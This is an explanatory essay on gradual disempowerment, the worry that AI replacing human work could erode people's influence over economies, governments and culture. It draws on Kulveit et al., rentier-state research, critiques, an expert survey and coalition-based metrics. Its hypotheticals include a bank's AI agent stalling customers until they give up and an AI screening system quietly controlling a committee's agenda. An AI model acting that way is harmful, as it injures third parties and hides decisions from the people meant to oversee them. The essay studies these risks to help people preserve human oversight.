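# Technical research on preserving human influence as AI enters economies and institutions

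## How economies and governments come to serve people

Human influence is people's ability to change what an economy, a government or another large institution does. People exercise it when they vote or strike and, less visibly, when they quit a job or buy one product instead of another. A small area of AI safety (the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm) covers what happens to this influence as AI systems take over work that institutions used to need people for, and what technical tools might preserve it. Most AI safety research is about whether a given AI system will do what its makers or users intend. The worry in this area is that people could lose influence even if AI systems do what their makers or users intend.

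Much of the argument comes from *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. For example, growers, shippers, roasters and baristas all help supply a cup of coffee because they are paid to, and hardly any of them know the woman who drinks it or care whether she enjoys it. She can pay them because somebody else pays her for her own work. Many people, each looking after themselves, end up producing what a stranger wanted without anyone having to be in charge of it.

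But the economy serves her only as long as her work is worth something to somebody. If her wage disappears, the growers will respond to buyers as before, but she will no longer be a buyer.

### Alignment, for a machine and for an institution

Alignment is the degree to which a system produces what people want. The definition is useful only if it specifies which people. A chatbot can be well aligned with the company that trained it but badly aligned with the customer using it, and an army can be aligned with its generals but not at all with citizens. The word applies to both machines and institutions, but they become aligned in very different ways.

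Developers train AI systems to serve people. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained to predict how text continues. This makes it knowledgeable but not especially helpful, so developers train it further, and a standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate program, called a preference model, that scores answers. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a human rater would pick the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop of trying, scoring and adjusting is called reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot toward the preferences of the raters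 and of whoever wrote their instructions.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps on its own. It searches for information, runs programs, sends messages or places orders, and uses the results to choose its next step. Agents matter more than chatbots for human influence because an agent can do a person's whole job. For example, an agent can replace an insurance clerk by reading the file, deciding the claim and sending the letter, while a chatbot only helps the clerk draft the letter.

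No one trains an economy or a ministry with a preference model, so any alignment they have with the people who live under them must come from another source.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues identify two sources of alignment between people's interests and the economies and governments they live under. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting and consumer choice. Implicit alignment is a by-product, because a system that depends on people's labour and cooperation has to keep them able and willing to work and cooperate.

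In the economy, shoppers explicitly align a firm when they stop buying from it because of how it treats its staff. Wages align firms implicitly, without anyone having to think about human welfare. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and the workers then spend the money, which gives firms a reason to make what workers want.

Citizens influence the state explicitly by voting. They also influence it implicitly because, as Jan Kulveit said in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, states need citizens to pay taxes and fight. A government whose people are sick, illiterate or furious collects less tax and fields a worse army, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has some reason to run schools and avoid provoking a general strike.

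Culture is the least obvious case. Readers who campaign against a demeaning stereotype in children's books until publishers drop it are acting explicitly. The implicit part is that, until very recently, every song and slogan needed a person to make it and other people to find it worth repeating, so whatever people saw no point in carrying tended to die out. (Tended to. Plenty of ideas that hurt their carriers have spread perfectly well.)

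The explicit levers may also depend on the implicit ones. A vote counts for more when voters can also withhold their work or their taxes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, warns that as people drop out of a society's central systems, they have fewer ways left to influence those systems. It is hard to check how much of today's alignment is implicit, because no large society has ever run without its people's work, though some states have run largely without taxing it.

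### States that live on oil

Economists use the word rent for income that comes from owning something, such as an oil field, rather than from working or taking risks. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the standard account of governments that live on rent. Because every economy contains some rent, he defined a rentier state by four conditions: rents predominate in the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people are involved in generating them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely. By his figures, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, which made up 60 to 80 per cent of GDP and supplied over 90 per cent of government revenue.

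The citizens lived comfortably, on the whole. Beblawi describes free or very cheap health care and schooling, of adequate and sometimes excellent quality, and government jobs for most who wanted one. Kuwait's government bought land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to market value. But citizens who paid virtually no taxes were, he wrote, "far less demanding in terms of political participation", and they received the benefits as a ruler's favours. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, a review of the later literature, describes the arrangement as a social contract in which citizens give loyalty in exchange for economic benefits.

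Some states still get little of their revenue from their citizens' work. Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that oil provides 90 per cent of the Iraqi state's income, and that the state employs about 40 per cent of the workforce at twice private-sector pay, largely to distribute the oil money. Taxes in the Gulf states raise less than 5 per cent of GDP, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies. Daoud also notes that Saudi Arabia plans to live increasingly on the returns from its investment fund. That looks much like a state living on capital it owns, an arrangement that does not require oil and in which citizens' work contributes little to the budget.

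Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes, and that a state using AI to run its economy and army could become authoritarian too.

The evidence that oil money does this is fairly good for the correlation and much weaker for the explanation. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) examined the 64 countries under authoritarian rule in 1960 and 50 more that later became independent under it. The more oil income a country had, the less likely it was to become a democracy, and none with high oil and gas income had done so. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a nontrivial negative association that varied considerably between regions and kinds of institution. But Ross also reports no consensus on the mechanism, and the effect seems to appear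 only after the 1970s, which any explanation based on taxes has to account for. Some political scientists deny that there is a general effect at all and trace the pattern to particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Researchers using the same data and mostly similar methods have disagreed about whether the effect exists.

Even if the finding is correct, it supports a narrower claim than the one about AI. According to Ross, oil's most robust effect is to keep autocracies from democratising. The evidence that oil brings down existing democracies is weaker. Norway, Britain and the United States had democratic institutions before they had oil industries, and they have kept those institutions. Kuwait's experience is therefore only a limited guide to whether AI revenue would lead citizens of a democracy to lose the vote.

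In other respects the comparison may understate the problem. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can all refuse orders. AI could in principle replace them too. Beblawi insisted that the rent must come from abroad, because he thought domestic rent always requires a vigorous productive sector, and so a productive class facing the rentiers. An economy that ran on AI could have such a sector without a productive class of people.

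### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the roles on which societal systems depend. CBS News illustrates how it starts with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner likes his staff. A competitor brings in robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and for less. Customers want cheaper hammers, so the owner must replace his staff or go out of business. Even though every machine does what its owner asks, the dismissed workers lose the wages that gave other people, such as coffee growers, a reason to produce things for them, and the state loses a reason to care what they think.

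People can lose their share of influence while remaining well off (relative disempowerment), or become unable to secure even basic needs (absolute disempowerment). The oil states partly illustrate the relative form, though most of their citizens never had much political influence to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a classification of the ways AI could end or permanently damage human civilisation, includes an outcome close to relative disempowerment, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but lose their say over where civilisation goes. It counts this outcome as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Even then, formal authority could survive, with parliaments continuing to vote.

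Kulveit and colleagues doubt that life would stay tolerable for people who were rich but had no influence, because keeping people flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people without influence have no obvious way to hold on to that share. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction. Whether each step towards that outcome follows is disputed.

This differs from the better-known scenario of a sudden AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, associates the sudden version with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky; in it, AI systems rapidly seize control. In the gradual version, as 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains, the AI systems aren't deceiving anyone. They follow directions, and competition pushes people to hand over more and more. So a perfect test for treacherous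 AI, which would be worth a great deal against a takeover, would find nothing here to detect. (The gradual accounts have a shared assumption of their own, which the critique singles out: that progress in AI continues without interruption.)

Gradual disempowerment also differs from a power grab, in which a small group, such as a general staff or the executives of an AI company, deliberately uses AI to put itself in charge. Nobody has to plan gradual disempowerment, and the hammer manufacturer may end up with no more influence than his former employees. However, each process can make the other more likely. Beblawi observed that the few who control a country's rent are well placed to take political power as well, and a would-be dictator who needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers has less to fear from the public.

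### What could be done about it

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds, and they divide unevenly between technical research and policy.

The first step is to measure how much influence has already moved from people to AI systems, and where. This is mostly a technical problem, because researchers have to work out what to measure and show that it tracks influence rather than, for example, the number of software licences a ministry has bought. Governments would still have to require companies to hand over the data.

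Nearly all measures to limit AI influence are policies, such as laws that reserve certain decisions for people, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on the income they generate. Engineers can help in small ways, for example by building systems that stop at set points and wait for a person to decide.

Strengthening human influence is only partly a technical problem. Researchers can build AI delegates, agents authorised to negotiate or decide on a person's behalf, and tools that help large groups reach decisions faster. But a delegate is of little use if the bank or planning office has no obligation to deal with it.

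The fourth response, system-wide alignment, means keeping a whole set of interacting people, AI systems and institutions responsive to people. It is included because the economy, state and culture affect one another, so a protection in one can fail under pressure from the others. This research is still theoretical and offers very little that a legislature could vote on.

None of this is a solution, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim it is. They think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

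## Why obedient AI systems may not preserve human influence

An AI system can do exactly what its operator asks and still leave other people with less influence. For example, a bank might tell an AI agent to cut the cost of handling complaints. The agent promptly pays customers who would probably win in court, and keeps asking the others for more documents until they give up. This does what the bank asked, but customers lose influence because the agent has replaced clerks who sometimes took their side.

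In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which include the claim that trouble in one institution spreads to others. The core of the argument is easier to test in five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures are partly aligned with the people who live under them.
2. Much of that alignment depends on their need for people's work, money and cooperation.
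3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI.
4. An AI system that obeys its operator pursues the operator's incentives more effectively than human staff would, including incentives that harm other people.
5. So people's influence can fall a long way without any AI system disobeying anyone.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims about the world, and evidence could show any of them to be wrong.

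Institutions are partly aligned only if what firms and governments do is related to what most people want. There is fairly good economic evidence that they are partly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. So most of the economy consists of people making things for other people.

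A society that stopped needing its people but kept serving them for generations would refute the claim about dependence. No society has yet stopped needing its people entirely, so for now the evidence comes from partial cases such as the oil states.

The claim about competition is the easiest to check. It would be false if firms that kept people in charge of decisions consistently did at least as well over many years as firms that handed the decisions to AI. Employment data can only partly test this, because a firm can keep its staff and still let AI decide. Low running costs are one reason to expect the automated firms to do better. Another is that a firm can copy an AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people also have to meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and AI has few equivalents. And once a job looks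 likely to disappear, people have less reason to spend years learning it, so human workers may become less skilled before AI is good enough to replace them.

The claim about obedience assumes that operators sometimes have incentives to act in ways that hurt other people, and that AI systems won't reliably refuse to help. The first assumption is plainly true. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. It had to rely on human lobbyists and scientists, some of whom could have quit or talked to a newspaper. A tobacco company with obedient AI agents would have been able to lobby more, with fewer leaks to the press.

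The conclusion is only that influence *can* fall. How likely this is depends on how well the premises survive the objections.

### Institutions that were never well aligned

Some critics doubt that there is much alignment to lose. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the majority generally lost. (Average and affluent citizens often wanted the same things, so ordinary people still got their way quite often, but perhaps not because anyone was listening to them.)

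Much of this is compatible with the argument, which requires institutions to be only partly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly don't claim that institutions satisfy people completely, and they take no position on whether institutions are just. They point out that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But those states still needed people, which tended to bring down regimes that neglected basic human needs and left their subjects with some influence, so even people with little influence have some to lose.

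Bad institutions also make obedient AI more dangerous. If a ministry already serves a few well-connected firms, an AI system that follows the ministry's instructions will help it serve those firms faster.

The objection is a more serious problem for the proposed remedies. If voters struggle to correct their governments now, while the state still needs their taxes and labour, a plan for parliament to step in later relies on a check that may not work even today.

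### Living on capital

People may not need wages if they own the machines. If AI makes capital enormously productive, shareholders will become rich, and households and pension funds can hold shares too.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea a more exact form in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose an AI system with goals of its own has a plan for gaining influence over the long-run future. People with similar resources, and with equally capable AI working for them, can use an analogous plan. They should therefore be able to keep roughly the share of influence they started with. (The name comes from a proof in game theory, in which the first player borrows whatever winning strategy the second player supposedly has.)

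A hypothetical example illustrates what the assumption requires. Suppose people own 90 units of capital, automated firms outside anyone's control own 10, and all of it earns 10 per cent a year. If people reinvest all their returns, they will keep their 90 per cent share indefinitely. But people need to spend some of their returns to live. If they spend 30 per cent of them each year, their capital grows at 7 per cent while the firms' grows at 10, and after about 80 years they own only half. If they instead keep their spending at its first-year level of 2.7 units, their share never falls below 86 per cent. So consumption does little to reduce the share held by people who are already rich and whose spending doesn't grow with their wealth.

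Bad investments are worse. If people's capital earns 5 per cent a year while the firms' capital earns 10, people are down to half of the total in 47 years, even if they spend nothing. If AI speeds up the whole economy and the returns rise to 20 and 40 per cent, this takes 14 years. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues from history that owning capital does not keep people in power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy was very strong at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Some aristocrats did well out of coal and canals, but most did not follow their example well enough to keep their position.

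People also wouldn't want to copy some strategies. A firm that doesn't need clean air can make money by polluting it, but a person who did the same would damage their own lungs. Keeping one's share also doesn't help people who start with none. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which AI would devalue.

The objection does expose a gap in the argument, though, because it isn't obvious how automated firms outside anyone's control would come to own anything. Companies have shareholders, who are people or funds acting for people. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems in effect owned assets themselves, or if the owners kept their shares but could no longer direct what they own. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen, because some AI systems might effectively own themselves and AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.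 If neither happens, AI would instead concentrate influence among a few rich people, which would be bad for everybody else but a different problem.

### Twice the income and a tenth of the share

Perhaps a small share would be enough if the economy grew fast enough. Suppose that output rises from 100 to 2,000, while the share that goes to people falls from 60 per cent to 6 per cent:

| | Before | After |
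|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,000 |
| People's share | 60% | 6% |
| People's income | 60 | 120 |
| Everything else | 40 | 1,880 |

People's income has doubled, but their share of total income has fallen by 90%. It is hard to say whether they are better off without knowing what they want to buy.

The "people's share" here is everything people receive, including wages and dividends. If wages fell to 6 per cent of output and human shareholders received the rest, the people's share would still be 100 per cent. So the example assumes that the other 1,880 does not go to people. Critch and Russell, two AI researchers whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, describe how this might happen. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals go through faster. Eventually they form a closed loop, buying from and selling to one another, and have no commercial reason to protect human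 beings.

The amount matters for anything the economy can make more of. If a course of antibiotics costs the same as before, a family with twice the income can buy twice as many. Most of what has made people richer over the last two centuries has been of this kind, and someone who cares mainly about medicine, food and entertainment might reasonably take the deal.

The share matters when people have to bid against everyone else for something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people and automated firms each spend a tenth of their income on it. At first people bid 6 out of a total of 10 and get 60 per cent of the land. Later they bid 12 out of 200 and get 6 per cent. The price of land has risen twentyfold and people's income has only doubled, so a plot that used to take a twentieth of a family's income now takes half. Even if people spent all 120 units on land and ate nothing, they would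 get only 39 per cent of it. (People who own land at the start would gain from the higher price, so a lot depends on who owns what.)

Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people could not afford even necessities in an economy that looked extremely rich.

Influence also depends mostly on people's share of total income. If people and automated firms each spend a hundredth of their income on lobbying, people start by outspending the firms by 0.6 to 0.4. After the growth, the firms outspend people by 18.8 to 1.2. Although people have doubled their lobbying budget, they can expect to lose most policy disputes, including those over whether they should keep their income of 120.

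### Property rights and elections

A property right is useful only if courts and police will enforce it. Today judges and police officers are people, most of whom own property, and they can refuse an order to seize a neighbour's house. If AI systems do most of the policing and much of the judging, that protection disappears. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, consider whether competition from AI could leave people too weak to preserve their property rights.

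Property rights may not be enough to preserve human influence. There is a reasonable case for optimism, since automated firms need property rights to trade with each other, and a court that lets somebody rob one owner worries all the others. But legal systems have often protected some owners while taking land from others, and commerce carried on. Owners can also lose political power while keeping their property, as the English aristocrats did when they lost theirs but mostly kept their estates.

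Elections are a better defence, because the law gives a vote to people who produce nothing. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work and won't be called up to fight, yet politicians court them. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that institutions serve only people they need. It is limited, though, because pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old too. There has never been an electorate in which nobody was needed. But established democracies have also kept their elections after finding oil, so there is no strong reason to expect governments to abolish voting.

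Elections could continue while votes have less influence over what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens struggle to criticise decisions they can't follow, and a government that can predict a protest can prevent it. Voters could still remove a minister, but the next one would rely on the same AI systems.

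### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

"Aligned AI" can mean several things, and some kinds of aligned AI make it harder to preserve human influence. AI that is aligned with its operator, for example, makes the operator better at acting on bad incentives.

Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse instructions that harm third parties, so that the bank's agent would decline to stall the customers. This would help, but a bank that saves money by stalling will look for a supplier whose agent complies, and suppliers whose agents refuse will lose business. Agents that refuse will remain in use only if the law requires them or if customers care enough to change banks.

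If people are losing influence because they don't understand what is happening, very capable and honest AI advisers might solve most of the problem. They could warn people and help them work out what to do. But people often do understand the situation. The hammer manufacturer who replaces his staff knows exactly why he is doing it, and a brilliant adviser would tell him to go ahead. He has no way to get his competitors to hold back too, so AI delegates that could bargain for binding agreements would be more useful to him than advice.

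Even if aligning individual AI systems is not enough to preserve human influence, it could still be necessary, and aligned AI could still help a great deal. The strategy-stealing assumption also depends on alignment, since people can't match others' investments through an AI system that is pursuing a different goal.

### What restraint costs

People would presumably try to stop their influence from disappearing if they noticed it, but they might notice late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by Korinek and Suh, in which AI automates tasks one by one until none are left. Wages rise at first and collapse only later, though still before the last task is automated. So for a while, wages and GDP, two of the numbers people watch most closely, would both look good.

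Even if people notice in time that they are losing influence, limits on AI, such as laws that reserve decisions for people, could reduce output. The more a limit reduces output, the more someone gains by getting around it.

Suppose a law requires a person to approve every insurance claim. An insurer with a million claims a year spends £10 per claim with a clerk and £2 without one, so breaking the law saves it £8 million. If regulators catch half of the offenders, the fine must exceed £16 million to make obeying cheaper. As AI gets better at judging claims, the savings grow, and so must the fine. The insurer can also technically comply by employing a clerk who clicks "approve" 2,000 times in an eight-hour day. The clerk then has about 14 seconds for each claim and approves them all without making any real decisions.

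The same pressure acts on countries. If two countries start with equal economies, and one limits AI and grows at 2 per cent a year while the other doesn't and grows at 8, the second economy will be about three times the size of the first after 20 years. The share of their combined output produced under the limits will have fallen from a half to about a quarter. Firms can speed this up by moving to the country without limits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least influence. They also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who write of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

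This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. They think these limits may still be worth having because they could give people time to find something more robust.

If every major economy agreed to the same limits, firms would gain nothing by moving and no country would fall behind by complying. But a country that secretly broke the agreement would gain a lead over those that kept it, and that lead would become more valuable each year as AI improved. The agreement would therefore need inspections, and checking who really makes the decisions inside another country's ministries is probably harder than counting its missiles.

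Measures that don't reduce output avoid most of this trouble. For example, employers have a reason to keep using an AI system that makes their human workers more valuable, so no inspector has to stop them from switching it off.

### The mechanism-based critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out most of the ways societies respond to threats. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which comparatively small harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

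Jedlička's main complaint is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He says the many feedback loops in both accounts all make things worse. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be historically odd. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it.

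He also thinks the scenarios ignore the effects of belief. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people may react to what they expect from AI long before it arrives. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation that AI is about to cross some technological threshold. The break might come as mass mobilisation against AI, followed by countermobilisation in its favour, and the future could branch or reverse. He concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.

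The criticism about opposition is largely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong public resistance would be or how early it would come. They do discuss how the state, the economy and culture might restrain one another, and give reasons to expect these checks to fail. But their argument doesn't rule out a general strike in the first years of mass automation, which could change the outcome completely.

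However, the critique doesn't show that resistance would succeed. People resist by striking, boycotting, voting and refusing orders, and the worry is that these lose force as institutions need people less. For example, a strike does little to threaten an employer who was about to dismiss the strikers. So the critique is more convincing about the early years, when people still have leverage, than about the later ones.

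Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also work against people. He lists attachment as well as reactance (the tendency to push back against pressure), and people who love their AI companions are unlikely to protest against them. He also lists lock-in, in which early choices become too hard to undo. Finally, he expects regimes to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes restraint a disadvantage for the slower ones.

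If the first big waves of automation lead to limits that last for years despite the cost, Jedlička will look right and the claim that competition decides the outcome will look much weaker. If they lead to protests and limits that firms soon evade, the gradual scenarios will look more plausible than they do now.

### What the experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how seriously specialists take this risk. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

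For each risk they said they knew about, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

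One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which 127 of the experts claimed expertise. It was not among the five risks rated most severe, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. It was also not among the five that experts picked most often when asked which three risks worried them most. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent, assuming pragmatic mitigations.

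The experts rated several related risks as worse. Power centralisation scored 3.47, with an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 11 per cent with mitigations. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, and its chance of catastrophe fell from about 17 per cent to 7 with mitigations. In the survey, competitive dynamics meant a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, rather than employers competing to replace their staff. Inequality and unemployment also had an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe with mitigations. So the experts were more worried about some possible causes of a loss of influence than about the loss itself.

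These numbers are a poor measure of gradual disempowerment because the experts were rating very different things under the same heading. The definition covered people who hand key decisions to AI, but also people who feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". One expert justified a 10 per cent chance of severe harm mainly by pointing to suicides linked to people relying on chatbots for emotional support. Another gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and 5 per cent with mitigations, because of gradual disempowerment and the locking-in of values.

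Five years is also a short time for a gradual process. One expert chose the risk as a top concern because they expected it to be neglected until 2030, even though the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come before then. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that gradual social and economic changes may be harder to picture than security disasters when using their severity scale, which could have lowered the scores.

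Other features of the survey probably pushed the scores up. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts in a subject also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. But the panel was moderate compared with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote. He put a 50 per cent chance on people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in human extinction.

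Saeri and colleagues draw on Kulveit and colleagues' argument to explain why some risks stayed high even with mitigations. They think safeguards on individual AI models can't fix problems that come from market structure and who gets the benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, lists competition policy and labour protections among the measures that might be needed alongside technical ones, and adds that some risks may require international coordination. The survey had no question about whether any of these measures would work.

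## Measuring who decides in institutions and the economy

Counting the groups that can settle a decision may be a better way to measure whether people are losing influence than counting votes or jobs. People can keep their votes and jobs while someone else, or an AI system, makes the decisions.

Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions, has a term for these groups. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, built a model on these coalitions for RAND, an American policy research organisation. (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same theory for the reverse purpose, to judge the ways in which a society could control AI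 systems.)

The model's three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. The model also includes three ways people can lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. These processes can continue until a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, which is the model's end state.

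### A committee of five

A small example shows how the metrics behave. Suppose a town's planning committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over the seats one at a time (AI enfranchisement), the coalitions change like this:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
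|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they agree on, and nothing can pass without at least one of their votes. With three, the AI systems can pass anything they agree on without a human vote.

Only the composition of the minimal coalitions shows when people lose control. Two of the obvious statistics do not show it. The size of a minimal coalition is three in every row, and the average number of people in one falls by 0.6 with each replacement, so the third replacement looks no worse than the second.

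The table also assumes that the members vote independently, which is doubtful if the AI members are copies of one AI system. Two copies that always vote alike win unless all three people oppose them, which would happen one time in eight if the people voted by tossing coins. Three copies that always vote alike win every time, even though the other two members are people. The three copies are in effect a single minimal coalition that decides everything, which is the model's end state.

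Disenfranchisement affects the number of minimal coalitions differently. Suppose AI does so much of the paperwork that the town decides a committee of three humans is enough. Any two can now settle a vote, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. If the town cuts the committee to one member, the only minimal coalition is that person, so a human dictator would fit the description of the end state even with no AI member. Five people who must all agree would also fit it, because the only group that can decide anything is all five. Someone monitoring progress towards the end state therefore has to check who is in the last coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

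An AI system can also gain power without holding a seat on a committee. If three of five human councillors always vote as the same AI adviser recommends, the adviser controls the committee, even though all ten possible three-person majorities on the official membership list are made up of humans. To detect this, an auditor has to find out how often the councillors depart from the advice, and why.

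### Choosing what the committee sees

Agenda control is even harder to see in the counts. Suppose all five committee members are human, and the town has six proposals for an empty site: a library, a clinic, flats, a park, a warehouse and a car park. An AI system screens the proposals and forwards two. The committee votes on those two as it always has, with ten minimal coalitions of three people each.

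The screening system may nevertheless have most of the power. Suppose each member ranks the six proposals without ties and votes accordingly, and the system can predict the votes. To get the warehouse built, the system only has to forward the warehouse alongside one proposal it would beat. This works for every proposal except one that would lose to all the others, and there can be at most one of those. So the system can pick the winner from at least five of the six proposals, and a majority will still have voted freely for the winner.

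The counts don't show the change because they start from the shortlist. Over the original six proposals, three members can get the clinic only if the AI screening system forwards it, so each minimal coalition consists of three members and that system. This description is much more accurate, but producing it requires knowing which proposals the system rejected. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options they never see.

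The town could keep the full list and let members add proposals back, or show them a random sample of the rejects each year. (Human officials have always drawn up shortlists too, so the fair comparison is with what they used to throw out.)

Some software companies are already moving towards letting AI set part of the agenda. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny created Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic. At step 4 of his scale, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, starts most of them. People set the general direction and intervene only for exceptions. Cherny puts Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4".

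### Indicators for an economy and a state

A parliament of 101 members has about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal majorities. That is too many to list, but knowing who holds the seats and how they vote is enough to measure who decides. Moon and Boudreaux think their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. A company board or a procurement office is an easy case, but an economy has no seats, so it is much less clear which coalition sets, for example, the price of bread.

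Kulveit and colleagues propose more ordinary statistics for whole economies and states, such as AI's share of economic output, as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. This share depends heavily on how statisticians value AI's work. Suppose an insurer pays clerks £1 million a year to handle claims and replaces them with an AI service that costs £50,000. If statisticians value the work at what the insurer pays, AI contributes a twentieth of what the clerks did, although it handles every claim. If competition then halves the price of the service, AI's share halves too, and human influence appears to recover. Statisticians could instead value the work at what people would have charged, but that would inflate AI's share, because AI also does a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

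Even a perfect figure for AI's share of output would not measure human control, because AI could produce 80 per cent of output under close human direction or 20 per cent without human oversight.

Spending that AI systems direct without human supervision is a better indicator, because it measures decisions. But supervision is hard to define. Suppose a marketing manager gives an agent £1 million a month, and it buys 50,000 advertisements. She set the total but chose none of the purchases. A useful statistic would record separately who set the budget, who chose the recipients and who could have stopped the payments. Banks mostly know whose account the money came from, which isn't enough to establish any of these. Statisticians would also need a baseline, because standing orders and automated share trading moved money without anyone approving each payment long before AI agents existed.

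For states, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, since citizens struggle to criticise laws they can't follow. Researchers can easily count pages and cross-references, but tax codes were hard to understand long before chatbots, and an AI system that explains a long bill accurately could make its readers more influential. A more informative test would ask legislators every few years to explain, without AI help, what a bill does and whom it affects. Their scores could fall even if bills stayed the same length, and page counts would not show that decline.

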